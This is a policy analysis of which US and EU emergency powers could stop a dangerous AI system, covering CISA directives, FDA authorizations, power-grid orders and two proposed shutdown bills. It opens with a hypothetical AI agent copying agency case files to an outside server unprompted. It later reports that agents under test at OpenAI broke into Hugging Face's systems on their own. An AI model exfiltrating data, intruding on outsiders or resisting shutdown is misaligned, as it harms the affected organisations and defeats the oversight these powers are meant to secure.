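Suppose forty civilian agencies use an AI agent to read email, update records and file forms, and one agency discovers that the agent has been copying case files to an outside server without being told to. CISA could issue an emergency directive, because the statute defines information security as protection from unauthorized access, use and disclosure, whether a person or a program is responsible. A directive against an agent that only gave citizens bad advice would be harder to justify.

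If CISA acted at noon, it might set these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | What an agency may not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Preserve logs:** tell the vendor and cloud hosts to keep all records of the agent's instructions and actions | Monday, 2 p.m. | Whether the vendor keeps such records, and whether the contract entitles the agency to them |
| **Revoke credentials:** cancel the agent's passwords, keys and access tokens | Monday, 6 p.m. | Which employees gave it access to their own accounts, and whether it created new accounts |
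| **Disconnect:** switch the agent off and block traffic to its servers | Monday, 8 p.m. | Which other services use the same servers |
| **Inventory:** list every copy, including those inside other products | Tuesday, noon | Which vendors built the agent into their software, and which employees signed up on their own |
| **Report:** send CISA the inventory, proof of disconnection and a list of affected files | Friday, 5 p.m. | Whether the agent or an employee took a recorded action |

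Agencies would save the logs first because cancelling an account may delete its history. The Cisco directive told agencies to disconnect compromised devices but leave them switched on, presumably for a similar reason. If the agent works through employees' own accounts, revoking its credentials may lock those employees out too. Disconnecting the agent could also interrupt benefit payments. Because CISA must choose the least intrusive means, it might let an agency keep using the agent for such work if a person approves each action.

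Agencies would probably have the most trouble with the inventory, as they did with Log4j. If each of the forty agencies runs 50 copies and together they find 95 percent, 100 copies will still be running after the deadline. A 2021 amendment lets CISA search federal networks for threats without notice, so it can look for these copies itself. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, leaving roughly 2,400 people at the end of the year, so it would struggle to check forty agencies in a week.

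If the agencies are too slow to stop an imminent threat, the Secretary of Homeland Security can authorize CISA's own systems to detect and block the traffic. The Secretary has to make this decision personally and notify the agencies beforehand.

The directive would protect only the agencies' information and systems. CISA couldn't order the vendor to retrain the model or to stop selling it to hospitals and banks. If the military used the same agent, the Pentagon would have to issue its own order.

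### Why so few companies sue

A directive is an instruction from the government to its own agencies. CISA acts subject to the President's direction, so an agency that objects can take the dispute to the White House but has no realistic way to sue. A vendor loses government customers, but it generally has no right to keep them, and a court may not hear its case before the emergency is over.

Kaspersky sued over an earlier and narrower ban than the one the Commerce Department issued in 2024. A binding operational directive of 13 September 2017, listed in CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*, ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress wrote a similar ban into law that December. Kaspersky brought two suits, both listed in Counsel Stack's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, and argued among other things that Homeland Security had not given it a fair hearing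 before acting. A district court dismissed both suits in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissals. Annulling the directive would not have helped Kaspersky, because the new law would still have banned its products.

In 2019 Congress added a clause allowing CISA to issue a binding operational directive without first notifying a company. The clause doesn't mention emergency directives, and CISA's procedures for those must provide for notice to affected third parties. The vendor of the AI agent could complain that it had no notice, but a court would be unlikely to put the agent back on federal networks on that ground. The vendor would have a stronger claim if officials had used the directive to punish it for its opinions, as Judge Lin found the government had punished Anthropic. Logs showing the agent copying case files would be good evidence that CISA had a genuine security reason for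 the directive.

### How far directives reach companies

Federal purchasing can extend a directive to companies that CISA has no power to command. On 25 February 2026 CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 on another type of Cisco network equipment. MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026) reports that agencies had until the end of the next day to list affected systems and until 5 p.m. on 27 February to patch them. That evening FedRAMP emailed every cloud provider in its marketplace. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave them the same deadline, about 47 hours away, to install the updates. Even providers without the equipment had to submit a form. Providers that did not meet these requirements risked corrective action, so they had a commercial reason to comply.

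But these instructions covered only the part of a provider's service that FedRAMP had authorized for federal use. An AI vendor with a separate government version could fix that version and leave its other customers exposed. A directive may not cover smaller contractors at all. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the June directive on patching does not apply to contractors. CISA instead told agencies to review the contracts of companies that support or operate their systems, which takes longer than emailing instructions.

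Other organizations may copy a directive voluntarily. The day after CISA issued 26-03, WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) urged water utilities to adopt it. ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) told banks about the June directive. These organizations don't have to report what they do, so nobody knows how many follow the advice, or how many do so correctly. In November 2025 CISA knew of multiple organizations that wrongly believed they had updated their Cisco firewalls, according to TechRadar's *CISA warns exploited Cisco flaws are a serious risk, so patch now*. A hospital using the same AI agent as the forty agencies could copy every step in the directive, but it would lack the government's purchasing power when asking the vendor to hand over the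 logs.

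## Emergency powers that permit and emergency powers that forbid

Restrictive powers, such as export-control letters, CISA's directives and the pandemic eviction ban, forbid or compel conduct. Permissive powers lift a legal barrier so that someone may do what the law otherwise forbids, such as give patients an unapproved vaccine. Permissive powers can seem faster to use, longer-lasting and less exposed to lawsuits. If they always were, anyone who wants to stop a dangerous AI system would be at a disadvantage, since an order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 is restrictive.

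### How an emergency use authorization works

Companies generally can't sell a drug, vaccine or medical device in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or licensed it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) explains. An emergency use authorization (EUA) permits the use of a product the FDA has not approved, or a new use of an approved one. Congress first wrote this power for military emergencies and extended it to domestic and public health emergencies in 2004, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products*.

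The governing section, 21 U.S.C. 360bbb-3 or the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2020), lays down five steps:

1. **Determination.** An official finds an actual or potential emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security can do this for an attack at home, the Secretary of Defense for a threat to troops, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a threat to public health. A formal finding that an agent is a "material threat" also counts. Outside the military, the danger must come from a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
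2. **Declaration.** The HHS Secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product, such as diagnostic tests.
3. **Review.** The FDA checks that the agent can cause serious illness, that the product "may be effective" against it, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
4. **Conditions.** Health workers and patients must learn, as far as practicable, that the product is unapproved, what its risks are, and that patients may refuse it. The FDA can also limit who may give the product and require reports of side effects.
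5. **End.** The authorization lasts until the Secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The FDA may revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria, or to protect public health or safety.

For ordinary approval, a drug company needs "substantial evidence" that its product works, normally from controlled trials. To authorize emergency use, the FDA only has to conclude that the product "may be effective", which it can do from laboratory data and small studies. The emergency-use law also commits these decisions to the agency's discretion, so courts can review very little.

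### Three authorizations in 2020

On 4 February 2020 the HHS Secretary issued the declaration for coronavirus tests, and the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. Within days, many public health laboratories found that the CDC's kits gave unreliable results. Other laboratories had developed their own tests. The FDA had generally let laboratories use such tests without an authorization, but because of the declaration it now expected them to get one first. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories start testing while it reviewed their applications.

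In March the FDA went further with antibody tests, which show past infection, and let manufacturers sell them without authorization if they had checked the tests themselves. Many unreliable tests reached the market. On 4 May the FDA told the manufacturers to apply for authorization.

On 28 March, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine tablets from the national stockpile for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence for the drug was thin, and in early June a large British trial found that it did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, citing the lack of benefit and the risk of heart problems. Doctors could still prescribe the drug because it remained approved for malaria.

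An association of physicians sued the FDA for allowing too little access to the stockpiled tablets. In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons v. FDA* (2021), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the association had not shown that the restrictions injured any of its members.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorization of the first vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later, on 11 December. An ordinary review takes six to ten months. The FDA had set a much higher standard than the statute required, asking vaccine makers for an efficacy of at least 50 percent and a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. In the companies' trial of about 44,000 participants, the vaccine had an efficacy of 95 percent. The companies had already spent months building factories and sending the FDA data before they applied, so the three weeks measure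 the speed of the legal process, not how long it took to get the country a vaccine.

### Where the FDA's power reaches AI

Emergency use authorization covers only medical products, so for most AI systems it is at best a model for a future law. But software can be a medical device, and in March 2021 the FDA used this power to authorize an armband that measured blood flow and applied a machine-learning algorithm to look for signs associated with COVID-19 infection.

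If someone released an AI-designed pathogen, the FDA could authorize an unapproved AI diagnostic tool within days, provided the tool's maker had some evidence that it worked. The FDA could not do this in response to a cyberattack on hospitals, even if patients died, because the attack would not involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. It also could not authorize an AI agent that repairs hospital networks, because such an agent does not diagnose or treat anyone.

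### Energy orders that permit and energy orders that compel

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the provision behind the orders that kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, can both compel plants to run and permit them to exceed emission limits. In an emergency, the Department of Energy may require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" it judges best. A plant that breaks an environmental law by obeying such an order is not liable for the violation, so grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region, ask for these orders in extreme weather to let power plants exceed their limits.

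The Department of Energy grants these permissions quickly. Its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., applied for an order on 1 September 2026 and received it the same day. The permissions also tend to be short. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes one from September 2023 that let 17 generating units in Texas exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

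Since January 2026 the Department has also covered the backup generators of data centres. Before a winter storm, it authorized the Texas grid operator to direct data centres and other large customers to run their own generators as a last resort. The grid operator was free to decide whether to use this power, but using it could require a data centre to run its generators. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much these generators ran.

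In May 2025 the Department began using the same provision to stop plants from retiring. It has done so with seven plants, apparently never at the grid operator's request. The orders waive some environmental limits, but their main effect is to make owners keep plants available that they wanted to close. They are therefore mostly restrictive, even though they don't require anyone to switch anything off.

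The Department justified the policy partly by citing demand from AI. In a July 2025 study, it projected that American electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, including 50 gigawatts from data centres. If plants retired as planned and few new ones opened, it expected shortages to rise from about 8 hours a year to 817. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department cautioned in the study that grid operators would not let new demand endanger the system this much. The figure is better read as a measure of how many planned data centres might have to wait for power.

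### Seven orders and one ruling

The Department issued 21 orders under section 202(c) between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the next two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The Department has routinely renewed the retirement orders, and Campbell received its seventh on 13 November 2026. If that order runs its full term, to 12 February 2027, the plant will have been under orders for 630 days.

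Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first order. According to a March report in Utility Dive, the Department replied that the Secretary has discretion to decide what an emergency is, and that an emergency need not be imminent. On 11 September 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges rejected this reading and annulled the order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*.

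The court started from the structure of the Act, which leaves decisions about building and closing power plants to the states. That division would mean little if the Department could override a state whenever supply might run short. The judges therefore held that the Department may use section 202(c) only when a threat to the grid's reliability needs immediate action from the Department rather than a state. The harm itself can be years away. In the court's example, a decaying nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years would qualify if it needed attention now and the state would not act in time.

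Campbell fell far short of this standard. The Department relied on a reliability assessment that found adequate resources for the region's peak demand that summer, and did not specify when or where a shortage might occur. It later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, but states and grid operators deal with that kind of problem through ordinary planning.

The court ruled 476 days after the order was issued and more than a year after it had expired. The ruling had little practical effect. The Department issued an order for a coal plant in Washington state the same day, three more for plants in Indiana and Colorado later that month, and the seventh Campbell order in November. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes the seventh Campbell order as defiance. The court had annulled only the first order,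 and challenges to the next four were still pending when it ruled. But its reasoning applies to any order with the same justification, and the Department has not identified a new danger at Campbell that would distinguish the seventh.

The Department has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Lotshaw's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* (2026), a group of states led by West Virginia supports the request. Michigan and the environmental groups oppose it. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) gives 10 December as the deadline for going to the Supreme Court. A timely request for rehearing normally resets that deadline, so the dispute could continue well into 2027.

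Consumers Energy, which owns the Campbell plant, says it has spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Danis (2026) argues in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that electricity customers across the Midwest will have to pay even if courts overturn the orders. The federal energy regulator has not settled this question for Campbell, and on 1 October it rejected a plan to recover the costs of the Washington plant.

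### Why permissions might do better

The case for permissive powers rests on four observations. Nobody has to use a permission, so officials face less resistance when they grant one. Few people have standing to sue over it, because standing requires an injury that the measure caused and a court can remedy. Those who benefit will lobby to keep it. And restrictions run into constitutional rights, such as property and free speech, that permissions rarely affect.

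The anthrax vaccine shows how the legality of an emergency measure can depend on whether it is compulsory. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from making soldiers take the vaccine, because the FDA had not properly approved it for inhaled anthrax. In January 2005 the FDA issued its first emergency use authorization, for the same vaccine, on condition that soldiers could refuse it. The judge then let the Pentagon resume vaccinating soldiers who agreed to it.

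The power-plant orders also offer some support. The lawsuits that the Congressional Research Service describes concern orders that delay plant retirements, while a waiver for one hot afternoon expires before anyone could get to court. Utility Dive reports that Tri-State and the Platte River Power Authority, two owners of the Craig plant in Colorado, told the Department that forcing them to keep a unit available takes their property without compensation. A company that only receives permission to run its plant has no such complaint.

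### Testing the claim

The claim is weakest on speed. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. Three days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in the United States, a restrictive order with enormous economic effects. The FAA was among the last major regulators to act, since China had grounded the plane on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The vaccine authorization took 21 days. Officials can stop something with only evidence that it is dangerous, but permitting it also requires some evidence that it works.

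Durability doesn't follow the claim either:

| Measure | Kind | Days in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine authorization | Permissive | 79 | The FDA revoked it for lack of benefit |
| Emission waiver for two coal units in Virginia, 2017–2019 | Permissive | 630 | A new transmission facility replaced the units |
| First vaccine authorization | Permissive | About 1,720 | The FDA revoked it in August 2025 |
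| Boeing 737 MAX grounding | Restrictive | 616 | The FAA approved a redesign |
| Orders to keep Campbell open | Mostly restrictive | 630 by February 2027 | Still in force in November 2026 |

These few prominent cases can't establish an average, but they suggest that a measure lasts as long as the problem it addresses or the government's interest in it. Restrictions can have lobbies too. Consumers Energy joined the Campbell case on the government's side, and the states that support rehearing want the Department to keep its power.

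The claim is strongest on lawsuits, but it needs qualifying even there, because a challenge depends on whether the measure injures someone able to sue, and a permission can do that. The 2012 rule that let Navistar sell engines above the pollution limit was purely a permission, and a court annulled it within 133 days after Navistar's competitors sued. In the Campbell case, the states and environmental groups sued, not the company under orders. The hydroxychloroquine authorization survived a legal challenge partly because nobody could show an injury, though the statute would have left a judge little to review anyway.

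By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at more than $18 billion. Yet neither Boeing nor the airlines went to court to get the planes flying again, and Boeing had recommended the grounding to the FAA. Few passengers would have boarded the plane while its maker was suing to keep it flying.

### The rival explanation: a licence already in place

A better explanation for the grounding may be that aviation depends on licences. The FAA must certify each aircraft design and each individual aircraft. When it grounds a plane, it withdraws a permission that the owner always held on condition that the plane was safe. Congress has also expressly authorised the FAA to issue emergency orders without notice. The FAA's engineers already have the design data, and the manufacturer has to satisfy them before the planes can fly again. By contrast, the struck-down pandemic rules on evictions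 and workplace vaccination imposed new duties on people who had never needed the issuing agency's permission.

An older grounding shows that the legality of an emergency ban can depend on which government licensed the aircraft. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. On 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's design certificate and separately barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European regulators inspected their planes and cleared them to fly later that month, but the FAA kept them out until 13 July. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held the ban on the foreign planes unlawful because the United States had agreed by treaty to recognize other countries' certificates.

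But fast restrictions can hold up without a licensing system. Food generally needs no approval before sale, and in 2011 Congress let the FDA order recalls of food that could seriously harm people. The FDA must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily, and must offer a hearing within two days of the order. It first used the power in April 2018, after tests found salmonella in a Las Vegas company's kratom products, which people take for pain and mood, and the company refused to recall them. So the more general explanation is that fast restrictions hold up when Congress has plainly authorized them for that kind of danger. Congress can do this most thoroughly through licensing, or more lightly through a recall power.

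### What follows for AI

No American developer needs a general federal licence to train or release an AI model, so there is no such licence for an agency to suspend. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to create a licence requirement by letter, relying on a disputed theory of what counts as an export. The FAA faced no such dispute over whether its powers covered the 737. Until Congress provides comparable authority over AI, agencies will be able to issue restrictive orders quickly, but those orders may not survive in court, and their effect will depend heavily on whether developers choose to comply.

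A licensing system could delay useful work even in an emergency. Laboratories that had working coronavirus tests in February 2020 lost weeks because they needed permission to use them. Security teams that wanted a new model to repair software during an attack could face similar delays. A licensing law for AI would therefore need its own version of emergency use authorization, with a lower standard of evidence, conditions on who may use the model, and a way to revoke the permission. Without a licence requirement, this power would have little use because there would be almost no restrictions to lift.

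Antitrust law could deter rival laboratories from agreeing to pause a release or share details of a dangerous flaw, so officials might want to lift that barrier. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. This process isn't especially fast. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the government completed such an agreement for medical supplies only in August 2020, five months into the emergency.

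Permissions for AI would also be harder to take back than permissions for drugs. The FDA could stop the supply of hydroxychloroquine from the stockpile in a day, but if an agency let a developer publish a model's weights for defenders to use, it could not recall the copies.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity would be a cruder way to stop a model, and Section 202(c) may not allow it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department has apparently never used the provision even to make a power plant reduce its output. The provision covers orders to generate and deliver electricity, and an order to withhold it from one customer would do the opposite. After the Campbell ruling, the Department would also have to show a risk to the grid that demanded its immediate response. An AI system attacking the grid might meet that test, but one attacking hospitals or banks would not. Even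 if the power were cut, a data centre with backup generators could keep the model running.

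## Powers designed for AI: voluntary reviews, shutdown bills and the EU

Congress has never given an agency a power designed to stop an AI model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and the federal government had to rely on its existing powers to respond. The government issued no public order, and OpenAI decided for itself which model to switch off.

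### What the government did after the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. The Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* explains that OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. During the test, agents running on these models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems without human direction. They reached some internal datasets and login credentials, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech site summarizing a Washington Post report. According to Hugging Face's account, cited by Fortune (2026), the attack took place on 9–13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

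ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who said OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face described it publicly on 16 July. The two companies made official contact around 20 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. An official with full authority to stop the test could not have done so in time, because apparently nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible.

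On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026) still described the response as limited. By then Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had hacked into three companies.

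The government does not appear to have used any emergency power against OpenAI, and none was well suited to the case. An export-control letter restricts foreigners' access to a model, but OpenAI was running these models itself. A CISA directive binds only federal agencies. Commerce could have demanded the test records under the Defense Production Act, but it could not have ordered the tests to stop. Prosecution would also have been difficult, because the main federal hacking offences require intent and OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone.

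Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, instead blamed the inaction on the President's ties to the technology industry. The legal difficulties can't fully explain it, since the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 offline a month earlier on a doubtful legal theory.

OpenAI voluntarily deactivated the unreleased model and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and published a technical report eight days later. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, writes that the company blamed a systemic failure of security and alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. The company said it had taken measures to keep agents from organizing complex attacks by themselves.

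These were real restrictions, but OpenAI could end them at any time and had commercial reasons to do so. In the week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409 and its voluntary reviews

The government already had a plan for examining powerful models before their release. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 letter. Besides CISA's tasks, the order (the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)) gave officials 60 days to design a review of new models:

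1. The government develops classified benchmarks that measure a model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
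4. The developer and the government may together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An unsigned draft had proposed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but couldn't hack would apparently fall outside the review.

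Under Section 3(c), the review provisions do not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer that skips the review does not violate the order. The order also gives the NSA no power to delay the release of a model it finds dangerous.

The framework has operated largely out of public view. The 60 days ended on 1 August, but the administration still had not released details by 6 August. Reuters had reported that only a few models would be tested. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether a participating developer could still share its models with foreign governments. Without published results, they also can't judge whether the reviews have found anything or changed a release.

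Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) writes that it is voluntary in form but has mandatory implications. The best evidence for this view is the Fable 5 letter and what the head of BIS said later, when he reminded companies outside the voluntary process that his agency had other tools for them. A developer that expects such a letter if it refuses a review has a strong reason to agree to the review.

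But an informal system like this differs from licensing in ways that hurt both sides. The government can't fine a developer for releasing a model without a review, and the developer has no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to challenge. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's answers, and that participants have limited ability to contest a designation based on classified evidence. Taking part may also expose a company to more probing questions about its training data and test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

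On 29 September the White House added another voluntary arrangement, an accord on "super intelligence" that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is not legally enforceable, so the government can't sue them merely for breaking it. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President used the unveiling to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

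### Two bills to stop dangerous models

Two days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the breach, House members introduced two bills that would let the government order a halt. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The table compares the texts the sponsors published.

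| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of Commerce |
| Consultation | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" exists |
| Harm | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; also loss of control, interference with a shutdown, or concealment by the system, even without such harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
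| Systems | Those developed with computing power worth over $100 million | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Companies | Those that offer the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Any developer that has trained such a model or started to |
| Duration | No fixed limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
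| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours; decision within 5 days | Hearing request within 10 days; decision within 30 days |
| Appeal to a court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
| Penalty for violating an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system, cut off users and suspend accounts. Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. If an incident occurred, the Secretary could order action "proportionate" to it, from blocking one account to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order, which CISA would then check.

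The FRONTIER Act would work in two stages. After a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that binds the developer on receipt. He would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A final order would require written findings and, if the developer asked for one, a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Each order would have to state what would end it, which the letter on Fable 5 did not do.

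The thresholds for computing power are close now, since 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. But as chips get cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the AI Kill Switch Act would cover fewer models unless Homeland Security changed the definition in its annual update. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if better training methods made smaller runs dangerous.

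### Would either bill have covered the breach?

Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered it. They also cited the government's action of 12 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters presumably had other scenarios in mind.

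They excluded incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could answer that the test effectively ended once the agents attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this answer because it requires a controlled environment. But OpenAI could argue that "other structured testing" is broader and has no such condition.

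The unreleased model would have been harder to reach because nobody outside OpenAI could use it and it had generated no revenue. If "such technology" means the particular system, even a newly released model would be exempt until the year after it had generated $500 million in revenue. Congress could fix this by counting revenue from all of a developer's systems.

The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use and does not exclude tests, but it requires a large scale of harm. The known damage from the breach was far below $1 billion, so Commerce would have had to show that the same models threatened much greater harm. The bill lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the dangers, and the attack on Hugging Face would have been good evidence that the models could carry one out. Whether a provisional order would have been justified depends on what OpenAI had already changed by 21 July.

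### How long a developer would wait for a judge

The FRONTIER Act would severely limit court review of provisional orders. Until Commerce issued a final order, a developer could challenge a provisional one only by claiming that the statute, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. It could not argue that officials had misunderstood the evidence. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get an ordinary review of it. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days, would have fit within that period.

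Commerce couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. A final order could be challenged in court as arbitrary or unlawful, and the courts would have to handle the case quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could petition the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order, but the shutdown would have no expiry date, and the Secretary wouldn't be required to lift it once the danger had passed.

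The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an export-control letter that Commerce sent mainly for that reason. Commerce might avoid this rule by giving a different reason, such as the risk that foreign spies would use the model, and a judge would have to decide how much of the decision rested on that stated reason.

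Neither bill appears to have advanced since the 3 November elections. PolicyRisk (2026) shows that the AI Kill Switch Act had at least eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, but no recorded vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the other bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Like the Remote Access Security Act, both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

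### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

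A case would normally go through these steps:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission demands the model's documentation and whatever else it needs to check compliance. It must explain the purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
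3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding instead.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the provider before imposing a fine.

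In an emergency the Commission might skip the evaluation and go straight to a restriction or recall. The Act expressly requires an evaluation that gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission asks for risk-reducing measures, but it requires only that a restriction or recall be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would object that the Commission can't impose the harshest measure on less evidence than a milder one. The Commission could reply that the Act sets different conditions for the two, but its legal position would be stronger after at least a quick evaluation.

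The provider also has a right to be heard and normally gets at least ten working days to respond. EU law allows a shorter procedure or a later hearing when the matter is urgent. Even with good cooperation, the full sequence would probably take months. A restriction could last indefinitely, because Article 93 sets no expiry date. The provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul the restriction and to suspend it in the meantime, but filing the case would not automatically suspend it.

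The Commission's power applies to the EU market, so a provider could withdraw a model from Europe and keep offering it in the United States. The EU AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An unreleased model attacking outsiders from an American laboratory would be a difficult case for the Commission, as it would be under the AI Kill Switch Act.

### How Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023

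A European regulator stopped an AI service before the AI Act became law. On 20 March 2023 a software fault at OpenAI exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

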